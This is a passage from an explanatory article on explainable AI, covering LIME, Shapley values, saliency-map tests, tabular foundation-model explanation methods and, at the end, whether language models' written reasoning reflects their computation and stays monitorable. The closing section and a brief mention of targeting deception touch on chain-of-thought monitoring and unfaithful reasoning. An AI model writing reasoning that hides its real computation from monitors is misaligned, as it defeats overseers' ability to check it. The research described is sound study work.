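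The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are far more capable than all three, though their developers don't publish their sizes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length has risen rapidly, and leading models often finish software tasks that would take a person hours, while Steerling fails to write most of the short functions in HumanEval.

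Madsen and colleagues think their scaling results make an interpretable leading model feasible. If they are right, the model's last step would be readable, but the much larger transformer that feeds into it would be no easier to understand than before. Gao and colleagues think training a leading model with their own method is infeasible, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

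They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple translators between the two at each layer. In an early test on a small dense model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. For a leading model, they propose explaining only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything the model does would take too many resources.

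## Tests of explanations added to an opaque predictor

Steerling's developers built its concept layer into the model during training. More often, a developer already has an accurate opaque model and wants to add explanations to its predictions. There are five main ways to do this. The table illustrates them with an invented opaque model that has refused a loan to the applicant from the earlier example, whose debts take up 42% of her income and who has made one late payment.

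| Addition | What it is | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input's contribution to one prediction | Debt +0.10, late payment +0.08, account age +0.03 |
| Surrogate model | A simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one | A small tree that makes the same decision for 90% of borrowers |
| Similar training cases | Past cases that resemble this one | The records of 15 past borrowers, five of whom defaulted |
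| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the outcome | "We would have approved the loan with debts at 35% of income" |
| Taught explanation | A reason that the model learns to predict along with the decision | "Too much existing debt" |

Taught explanations require a different training procedure. The other additions work with a finished model.

### How LIME explains one prediction

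Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around a single prediction. A model that is too complex to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear close to one case. For a photograph or a product review, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
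2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the opaque model on all of them.
3. Give each copy a weight of π = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Pick the few parts that matter most, and fit a linear model to the opaque model's outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

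Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, z runs over the altered copies and Ω penalizes complexity.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Removing patches can't reveal that the model relies on the sepia colour, because the colour covers the whole photograph. They also warn that no linear explanation will be faithful if the opaque model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained.

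### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a baseline plus one contribution per input. They proved that only one set of contributions has three properties:

- The baseline and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction.
- A missing input contributes nothing.
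- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

These contributions are the Shapley values, which come from game theory. For input i out of M inputs,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. It equals the average change in the expected output when the input being scored is added, over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

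Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other records. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, runs the model on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. If the model has M inputs, a subset with s of them present gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting recovers the Shapley values if the regression includes every subset. TreeSHAP, a faster method for tree models, uses the structure of the trees.

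When missing feature values are filled in independently, each Shapley value for a GAM without pair terms is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. The earlier lending example used the same rule to compare the applicant with the average applicant. The attribution loses little here because the model is a sum, unlike most opaque models.

### Three models with the same attribution

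Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant has too much debt, x₂ is 1 if she has paid late, and the baseline is an applicant with neither problem. One lender's risk score is "x₁ AND x₂", which is 1 only if both problems are present. For an applicant with both, adding debt first changes the score by 0, and adding the late payment then changes it by 1. In the other order, the late payment adds 0 and debt adds 1. Each input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 1/2.

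A second lender uses (x₁ + x₂) / 2. Each problem adds 1/2 in either order, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. The values are also 1/2 and 1/2 for "x₁ OR x₂", where whichever problem comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0.

| Model | Shapley value of each input | LIME coefficient of each input | Score after fixing one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
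| x₁ OR x₂ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

If all three lenders refuse scores of 0.4 or more, the applicant has to fix only one problem to get a loan from the first lender, but both to get one from either of the others. She can't tell from her Shapley values which situation she is in. The values are correct and add up to her score, but they reduce the model's outputs for several combinations of inputs to two numbers.

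LIME does distinguish the models in this example. The table assumes that it uses each of the four combinations once and halves the weight for every problem removed, but its coefficients depend on this weighting. If each removal multiplies the weight by w, the coefficient for the AND model is 1 / (1 + w), which ranges from 1/2 when all copies count equally to almost 1 when only the closest ones matter. With w = 1/2, the surrogate for the AND model also gives the applicant a score of 8/9 instead of 1.

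### IBM's taught explanations

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, proposed training models the way a supervisor trains a new loan officer, with past applications, the right decision on each and the reason for it. Each training record contains the inputs, the decision and an explanation. The simplest version of this IBM method merges the decision and explanation into one label, so "refuse" becomes "refuse: low salary" or "refuse: too much debt". Any ordinary classifier can learn these labels, and the software splits each predicted label back into a decision and a reason.

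Hind and colleagues tested training models on reasons as well as decisions, using two artificial tasks. For tic-tac-toe, they labelled 4,520 positions with a preferred move and the reason for it, such as winning or blocking the opponent. A small neural network trained only on the moves chose the right one 96.5% of the time. When also trained on the reasons, it chose the right move 97.4% of the time, and got both the move and the reason right 96.3% of the time.

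The other task used the FICO credit data, which contain no reasons. The team took the two rules from IBM's winning contest entry, changed the outcome of every loan that contradicted them, and derived eight possible reasons from the rules. A random forest then predicted the outcome correctly 99.6% of the time and the reason 99.4% of the time. The rules had matched only 72% of the real outcomes, so the team must have changed about 28% of them. The experiment shows that a forest can learn two short rules, but it is no evidence that a forest could explain real defaults. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high.

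A taught reason also may not reveal how the model reached its decision. Suppose loan officers refuse people with low salaries, most of whom live in a few postcodes. A model could learn to answer "refuse: low salary" for those postcodes without using salary. Its reasons would match the officers' in almost every test case, but a well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes would be told, falsely, that their salary was low. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that TED seeks to replicate a human expert's reasoning rather than probe the model's.

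TED's reasons use the experts' own terms and can refer to ideas that are not inputs, such as untrustworthy information. An auditor can also list in advance every reason the system might give. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) adds versions that predict the decision and the reason as separate tasks, or infer them from similar training cases. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), TED works best when people record decisions and reasons together. Adding reasons to actual outcomes is much harder, since a loan application rarely shows why the borrower later defaulted.

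### Rudin's argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that people can understand, meant to imitate the opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the opaque model unnecessary, so if the opaque model is needed, any explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

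A lender can partly test a surrogate by running it and the opaque model on the same applicant and checking that they make the same decision. Checking the reasons is harder, because a surrogate can match every prediction while using different inputs. Rudin raises this objection to ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS, and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

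Rudin's argument is strongest against a single surrogate for the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. The argument in its strict form also doesn't apply to Shapley values, because they can be exactly right for every applicant and still not replace the model. But Rudin also objects that a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful, and this does apply to Shapley values. In her example, a heat map of the pixels that mattered in judging whether a photograph showed a husky looked almost the same as the map for whether it showed a flute.

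### Randomization checks on heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

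The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomized several layers, although the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original map.

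*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test when images contained two objects and only one determined the label.

The result of a randomization test also depends on the similarity measure. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the LIME and KernelSHAP maps of two fully randomized networks correlated at about 0.86 with the original maps on a measure of visual structure, but their pixel rankings had little in common with the original rankings. Both methods divide the photograph into patches without using the network, so the patch borders remain in the maps after randomization. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a map that had a similarity of 0.963 to the original on one measure after randomization, but the most important tenth of the patches in the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about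 what chance would produce.

An explanation that fails a sound version of this test, by staying the same when the network's weights change, has a serious fault. Passing proves little, because a meaningless picture computed from the weights would also change.

### Why explanations disagree

According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients often gave contradictory explanations on four real data sets. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP sometimes disagree even about whether a range of input values raises or lowers a prediction. The paper treats agreement between the methods as a sign that an explanation is robust.

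Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. For the AND model, LIME's 2/3 and the Shapley value of 1/2 differ because they measure different quantities. But KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a difference between them must come from sampling error or from how they fill in missing inputs.

Explanation methods can also agree and all be misleading. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME changes inputs independently, while KernelSHAP combines the applicant's values with those of other people. Either method might run the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats impossible ones fairly, and both methods might then give harmless-looking reasons.

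Explanations also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP attributions for models that made the same predictions and found that the attributions still differed. In the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found that shuffling the external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. An explanation of either model is therefore a poor guide to what the data show about default.

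In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) draw on an earlier distinction between attributions that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". A refused applicant needs the first kind, while a biologist looking for risk genes may want the second. Their tool estimates attributions from the inputs and predictions alone, without running the model. They acknowledge that it can't recover a particular model's Shapley values, because models with identical predictions can have different ones.

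Some benchmarks mix the two aims. Suppose a scale measures a parcel's weight plus vibration from the floor, and a second sensor measures only the vibration. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the weight but removes noise from another input. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that popular methods give credit to suppressors, even in linear models, and treats this as a fault. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses images in which a shape determines the class and the background noise acts as a suppressor, and it counts only the shape's pixels as correct. But if a network uses the background to cancel noise, a faithful explanation has to include the background and will score worse as a result.

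### Benchmarks with known answers

The most direct test applies an explanation method to a model whose workings are known. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words from any one review. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This showed that LIME could identify the inputs a simple model used, but not that it got the size or direction of their effects right.

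In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that each had one known behaviour. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions for three of these networks. In the network with conflicting inputs, some inputs cancel the effects of others.

| Method | Weighted sum | AND of ten inputs | Conflicting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (plain linear version) | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.179 |
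| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.470 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |

Every method was accurate on the weighted sum, where a person could have read the weights directly. The AND network was harder. Its correct answer divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to reverse the output. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, giving every input zero credit would produce an error of about 0.09. LIME's error was only slightly smaller than that, and KernelSHAP's was almost four times as large. Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity as KernelSHAP and came close to the correct answer, so KernelSHAP's error probably comes from its estimates, not from Shapley values themselves. In a separate test on text, however, sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods.

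The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular program's version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method. That version had an error of 62.9 on one network, but the error fell to zero when the team applied DeepLIFT as its inventors had recommended.

Attributions were better at revealing a shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information about the shape, about 95% of a convolutional network's attribution fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to about 50%, which correctly suggested that the network was using the background.

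Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compared nine explanation methods on images, time series and tables in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. For images, they drew artificial birds and removed one part at a time, such as the beak or a wing. They took the resulting change in the network's output as that part's correct importance. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures were familiar to the network. They then turned the birds' outlines into time series and repeated the test. For tables, they lowered each input by one of 100 small steps. A similarity of 1 means that the explanation divided the importance correctly.

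| Method | Tables | Images | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | not tested |
| LORE | 0.78 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE | not tested | 0.34 | 0.52 |

LORE fits a local decision tree, and RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes. No method came close to the correct answer on images or time series. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 on time series may be due to its settings, since it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate input.

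The results for tabular data favour the gradient because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and the correct answer was also based on a small change. KernelSHAP instead compared each input with a value of zero. If a lender's score jumps when debts pass 40% of income, reducing debts from 60% to 59% changes nothing, but reducing them to zero may change the decision. A method can therefore do badly on this test and still answer the applicant's question well.

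Tests on models trained for realistic tasks also give mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked SHAP and LIME on many equally good models. On California house prices, each method failed the paper's faithfulness test in 6% of cases. On wine quality, where the chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. A related score, which is about 0 for random attributions, fell from 0.63 on house prices to 0.29 on wine quality for SHAP, and from 0.71 to 0.31 for LIME.

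*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but SHAP did not reliably predict their direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. One possible reason is that a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times its difference from its average, so the sign of the Shapley value can change from case to case while the weight stays the same.

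### Which change would reverse a refusal

These results support Rudin's warning against treating an attribution as an account of how a model works. But people often have narrower questions, and an explanation can answer one of them correctly without describing the rest of the model. Hind and colleagues note that people affected by a decision want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result, while developers want to find faults in the model.

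A counterfactual addresses the question of what to change. The software searches for an altered application x′ that minimizes

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "approve"

where x is the original application. If the search finds that the refused applicant would have got the loan with debts at 35% of her income, the lender can confirm this by running the model once more. The statement is then exactly true of the model, however complex the model is. Rudin's argument doesn't rule this out, because a list of such statements, one for each applicant, would not replace the model.

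It is harder to prove that the change is the smallest possible, since the search may have missed a smaller one. The answer also depends on how the developer measures the size of a change, such as whether cutting debts by seven percentage points counts as smaller than waiting two years for an account to age. The software may suggest something impossible, such as becoming younger, unless the developer forbids it. The advice can also become outdated if the lender retrains the model before she applies again.

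*XAI-Arena* (2026) reports ratings of several explanation methods. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ranked first for helping people act and last for transparency. Raters also scored it much lower than SHAP for faithfulness, which is strange because a single run of the model can confirm a counterfactual. They may have been judging how much of the model each explanation seemed to cover.

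An explanation can also list similar training cases, which show only how comparable people fared in the past. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, find such cases with a tabular foundation model. The network turns every record into a list of numbers, and the software selects the past records whose lists point in the direction closest to that of the new record's list. A loan officer can confirm that those borrowers exist and check what happened to them. The cases also affect the prediction, because the software uses them to adjust a linear model that all applicants share. However, the officer can't see why the network gives those borrowers and the new applicant similar lists.

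Narrow answers can also hide a problem. The applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with lower debts, but not that an otherwise identical applicant from another postcode would have got it with the same debts. A regulator with access to the model could test this by changing the postcode and running the model again, but only if it thought to check postcode. With a readable model, the regulator could see whether postcode was an input.

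## Experiments that use an opaque model to build a transparent one

When a developer adds an explanation to an opaque model, the opaque model still makes the decision. A developer can instead take information from an opaque model and have a readable rule make the prediction. For tabular data, tabular foundation models are the natural source of this information because they lead the benchmarks. How much this helps a reader depends on how much processing the opaque model does before the readable rule is applied.

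### How TICL3 fits a rule for each case

Eisenberg and colleagues call their method TICL3. Its search for similar past cases is only one part of it. For a lender, the whole procedure would run as follows:

1. Split the past loans into five groups. A foundation model, TabICLv2, predicts the chance of default for each group from the other four. The software stores each prediction together with the network's representation of the loan, which is a list of numbers.
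2. Fit one linear model, shared by all borrowers, to the stored predictions. It learns from the network's probabilities and never sees the actual outcomes.
3. For a new applicant, find the 400 past loans with the most similar representations. The most similar get the most weight.
4. Fit a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those 400 loans.
5. Add the two models together to get a single linear rule for this applicant.

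The rule's score splits exactly into a baseline and one contribution per input:

score = baseline + Σ (pⱼ + dⱼ)(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the shared coefficient for input j, dⱼ is the local correction, zⱼ is the applicant's value and z̄ⱼ is the average value in the training data. In an invented example that ignores the program's rescaling of inputs, the shared model adds 0.005 to the risk for each percentage point of debt relative to income, and the local correction adds 0.003. The applicant's debts are 42% of her income, 12 points above the average of 30%, so they contribute 12 × (0.005 + 0.003) = 0.096. If her late payment contributes 0.12 and the baseline is 0.18, her score is 0.18 + 0.096 + 0.12 = 0.396.

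For a yes/no outcome, the score is the predicted probability, unless it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 and the software clips it. With more than two outcomes, the software also rescales the scores to add up to 1, so the contributions may no longer add up to the probability.

### TICL3's accuracy

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL3 on four collections of classification problems, for a total of 386 evaluations. The table shows average accuracy.

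| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | TICL3 | CatBoost | EBM without pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

Overall, TICL3 was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, in 266 evaluations (69%). On 119 regression problems, it also ranked between TabICLv2 and CatBoost.

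The comparison probably favors TICL3 because no model could train on more than 1,600 rows, CatBoost ran with fixed settings, and the EBM had no pair terms. Even so, the EBM matched CatBoost on BeyondArena.

TICL3 took 27 milliseconds on average to make a prediction and compute the contributions that explain it. LIME took about 15 seconds per case to explain the same predictor, and KernelSHAP took about 54, because both have to rerun the whole procedure on many altered copies of the case.

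### What TICL3's contributions leave out

The contributions describe only the final rule. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how the inputs affected the choice of similar rows or the fitted coefficients. An input with a coefficient of zero may still have changed the prediction by affecting which rows the software selected.

An experiment on ten data sets suggests that this hidden part matters a great deal. The shared model alone was right 76.1% of the time. Adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%, but a local model without the shared one did just as well, at 90.2%. For 32% of the cases examined, that local model gave every input a contribution of zero, so its prediction was just a weighted average of the network's predictions for similar rows. Adding the shared model gave every case at least one nonzero contribution.

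The baseline, which differs from case to case, can hide the same thing. If the network placed two applicants among different borrowers, they could have identical contributions but baselines of 0.10 and 0.60. A loan officer would see that the second applicant's baseline was high, but not why.

Eisenberg and colleagues also used artificial data in which the sign of one input, the gate, determines which of two formulas produces the outcome. The gate matters in every case. But if it has the same sign in all the selected rows, they all follow the same formula, so the gate's contribution in the local model may be close to zero.

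Eisenberg and colleagues scored how well each method identified the inputs that had produced the outcome, with 1 as a perfect score. TICL3 averaged 0.54 over four such tasks, more than the other transparent models, while LIME applied to TabICLv2 averaged about 0.71. They don't treat LIME as a direct competitor because its scores make no predictions, but a biologist looking for risk genes might still prefer its results.

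The applicant also can't use her coefficients to plan. If she cuts her debts by ten points, the network's representation of her changes, and the software may select different rows and fit different coefficients. The only reliable way to find out what would happen is to rerun the whole procedure.

### KernelICL's weighted past cases

KernelICL makes the similar rows themselves the explanation. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with a weighted average of past outcomes:

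prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

For a lender, yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. In the main version, each weight is proportional to exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the network's representations of the applicant and the past borrower, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. The team then trained the network further on artificial tables to adapt it to the new last step.

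On 55 yes/no data sets, KernelICL was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model. The loss in accuracy is tiny, but KernelICL gives weight to too many rows for a person to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), which is the effective number of rows in the average. Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8. KernelICL's perplexity averaged 29% of the number of training rows. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 past loans might need to read the equivalent of 2,900 files to check one decision.

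Using only the five nearest rows makes the explanation short enough to read but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. KernelICL was still about 5 points more accurate than ordinary nearest neighbours when both used similar numbers of rows.

A person using the five-row version can look up every case behind a prediction but has to trust the network's measure of similarity. One test on diabetes records is mildly reassuring. KernelICL's neighbours were more similar to the patient than ordinary nearest neighbours were in blood glucose and body mass index, both major risk factors, but less similar in skin thickness and insulin. KernelICL classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly, and the ordinary method 68.8%.

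The weights may also depend on the outcomes they average. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested five public tabular foundation models and found that changing one row's label changed the weights on the other rows' labels. In their example, a model predicting house prices might give little weight to one unusually high sale, but more if neighbouring houses also sold for a lot.

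Nguyen and colleagues didn't test KernelICL, but they point out that its representations come from the inputs and labels together. Suppose a past loan with a weight of 0.2 is wrongly recorded as a default. Correcting the record would lower the prediction by 0.2 if the weights stayed fixed, but the correction may also change the weights. TICL3's choice of rows has the same weakness, since its network also reads the labels.

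### Choosing a GAM's interaction terms with TabPFN

TICL3 and KernelICL need a foundation model for every prediction. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use one only while building the model. Their method, TabDistill, helps to decide which combinations of inputs should get their own term in an EBM:

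1. Give TabPFN the training data.
2. For each record, hide various sets of inputs and observe how TabPFN's output changes. A program called SPEX uses the results to find groups of two or three inputs that have a strong joint effect.
3. Count how often each group appears across all the records, and keep the most frequent ones.
4. Train an EBM with those groups as extra terms. The EBM learns the shape of each term from the actual outcomes.

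The team used 79 small data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked nine ways of choosing terms, seven of them versions of their own method. In regression with only one term allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82, ahead of FAST, the EBM's usual screening method, at 3.56. With eight terms, the ranks were closer, at 4.23 and 4.91, as expected when most of the useful terms fit anyway. In classification, FAST had the better average rank on AUC with five or six terms. Ranks don't measure how much accuracy a better choice of terms adds.

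FAST considers only pairs of inputs, whereas TabDistill can suggest groups of three. On 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500s, it selected longitude, latitude and model type, because prices varied with location differently for sport models than for others. A reader can inspect this term as two maps, one for sport models and one for the rest. A GAM with three-input terms can also solve the three-switch parity problem, which a GAM limited to pairs cannot. Such terms become hard to read when all three inputs take many values.

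This design requires less trust than TICL3 or KernelICL because the finished EBM doesn't use TabPFN, and its curves and tables show everything that goes into a prediction. Jia and colleagues warn that TabPFN's biases can lead to spurious terms, but an analyst can plot a suspicious term, remove it and see whether accuracy on held-out records falls. The EBM is somewhat less accurate than TabPFN. In a comparison of six models on regression problems, the EBM with four terms derived from TabPFN had an average rank of 2.26, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30.

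### XNNTab's named rules

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) looks for readable features inside an ordinary neural network trained on tabular data. A sparse autoencoder converts the network's last hidden layer into a set of features, only some of which are active for any one record. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program names each feature by searching for a short rule that describes the training records on which the feature is most active.

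The table shows results for two of the seven data sets. The score is macro F1, which weights every class equally, so a model that misses the rare classes scores badly even if most of its predictions are right.

| Model | Credit_g (1,000 records) | Car (1,728 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.701 | 0.358 |
| Decision tree | 0.645 | 0.932 |
| XNNTab | 0.700 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.693 | 0.955 |
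| XGBoost | 0.716 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression did as well as XNNTab on the credit data, so a lender would gain nothing from the more complicated model. Logistic regression failed badly on the car data, but a decision tree came within 0.023 of XNNTab, so the failure shows only that this problem doesn't suit a linear model. The gap between the tree and XNNTab was wider on a data set of hand gestures, where the tree scored 0.448 and XNNTab 0.634.

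XNNTab's rules are post-hoc descriptions of its features, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. On census data used to predict income, one feature's rule is "not married, education level below 13 and capital gain of at most 8,028". Every training record that fits this rule activates the feature strongly, but the rule covers only 76% of the strongly activating records. For the features of a spam filter, the rules cover between 31% and 56% of such records. The model also uses some features that have no rule.

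The prediction also depends on exactly how active each feature is, which a yes/no rule can't express. The features may therefore leak information, as in concept bottleneck models. The accuracy figures were measured with the network's features and would probably fall if the rules replaced them. The number of features is another obstacle. A spam decision uses about three on average and a credit decision 19, but classifying the type of forest on a plot of land uses 115.

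The weighted sum is therefore transparent, but a reader has to trust both the names of the features and the network that computes them.

### Distillation into boosted trees

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student then makes all the predictions, so its faithfulness to the teacher is not a concern. Whether people can read the student depends on what kind of model it is.

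In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distilled foundation models into boosted trees on 153 data sets, mainly for speed. As in TICL3, they withheld each record's label from the teacher when it predicted that record. When the label was included, the teacher gave the true class a probability above 99.9%, so its predictions gave the student no information beyond the labels.

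| Model | Average AUC | Time per prediction run |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms on a graphics chip |
| XGBoost trained on the teacher's outputs | 0.882 | 1.9 ms on an ordinary processor |
| CatBoost trained normally | 0.876 | 1.2 ms on an ordinary processor |
| XGBoost trained normally | 0.872 | not given |

The student closed just over a quarter of the gap between ordinary XGBoost and the teacher, and ran about 80 times faster than the teacher. But it consists of up to 300 trees of up to 64 leaves each, so it is as opaque as any other boosted model. *TabDistill* (2025), a different method from Jia's with the same name, distils transformers into small neural networks, which are also opaque.

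A developer could instead choose a readable student, such as TICL3's shared linear model. That model's accuracy on the ten data sets was 76.1%, which shows how much a very simple student can lose, though an EBM or a small tree might lose less.

A readable model trained without a teacher can also come close to an opaque model's performance. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared models on 16 health data sets with yes/no outcomes. The best teacher, a foundation model, had an average AUC of 0.875, and the best LightGBM student had 0.865. Logistic regression, trained directly on the actual outcomes, reached 0.857. A hospital that used logistic regression would lose 0.018 in AUC compared with the best foundation model, but its doctors could read the weights of a model with at most 40 inputs.

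## Written reasoning and internal features as added information about language models

An EBM built with TabDistill can replace the foundation model that suggested its terms, but no readable model can replace a leading language model. Models with concepts built in, such as Steerling, are far less capable. Understanding the leading models therefore depends on augmentation. The added information comes mainly from the reasoning a model writes before its answer and the numbers it computes internally.

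Both sources can support three different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from written reasoning | Evidence from internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The reasoning mentions it | A simple model can predict it from the internal numbers |
| The model uses it | Changing the reasoning changes the answer | Changing the internal numbers changes the answer |
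| A person can act on it | Readers predict or correct the model's behaviour better with the reasoning than without it | People do so better with the internal information than without it |

### Why written reasoning can carry computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and using them when it produces later tokens. Asked for 17 × 24 + 58, a model might write 408 and then 466. If someone changes the 408 to 418 and the model goes on to answer 476, it used the written number to compute its answer. If it still answers 466, it either corrected for the error or didn't need the written step.

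On an easy question, the network may have computed its answer before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning only justifies that answer. Whether a model needs its written reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured this need by how much a model's accuracy dropped when it had to answer immediately. On puzzles that involved multiplying large numbers, the drop was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5. Most models could solve the study's logic puzzles immediately, but OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b needed its reasoning.

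Researchers have also altered the written reasoning directly. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), these changes affected four models' answers more in languages with less available text, especially on knowledge questions. Perhaps models can recall some facts immediately in English but need to reason their way to them in languages they handle less well. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes other work which found that models often commit to an answer early, and that changing roughly the last fifth of the reasoning has little effect.

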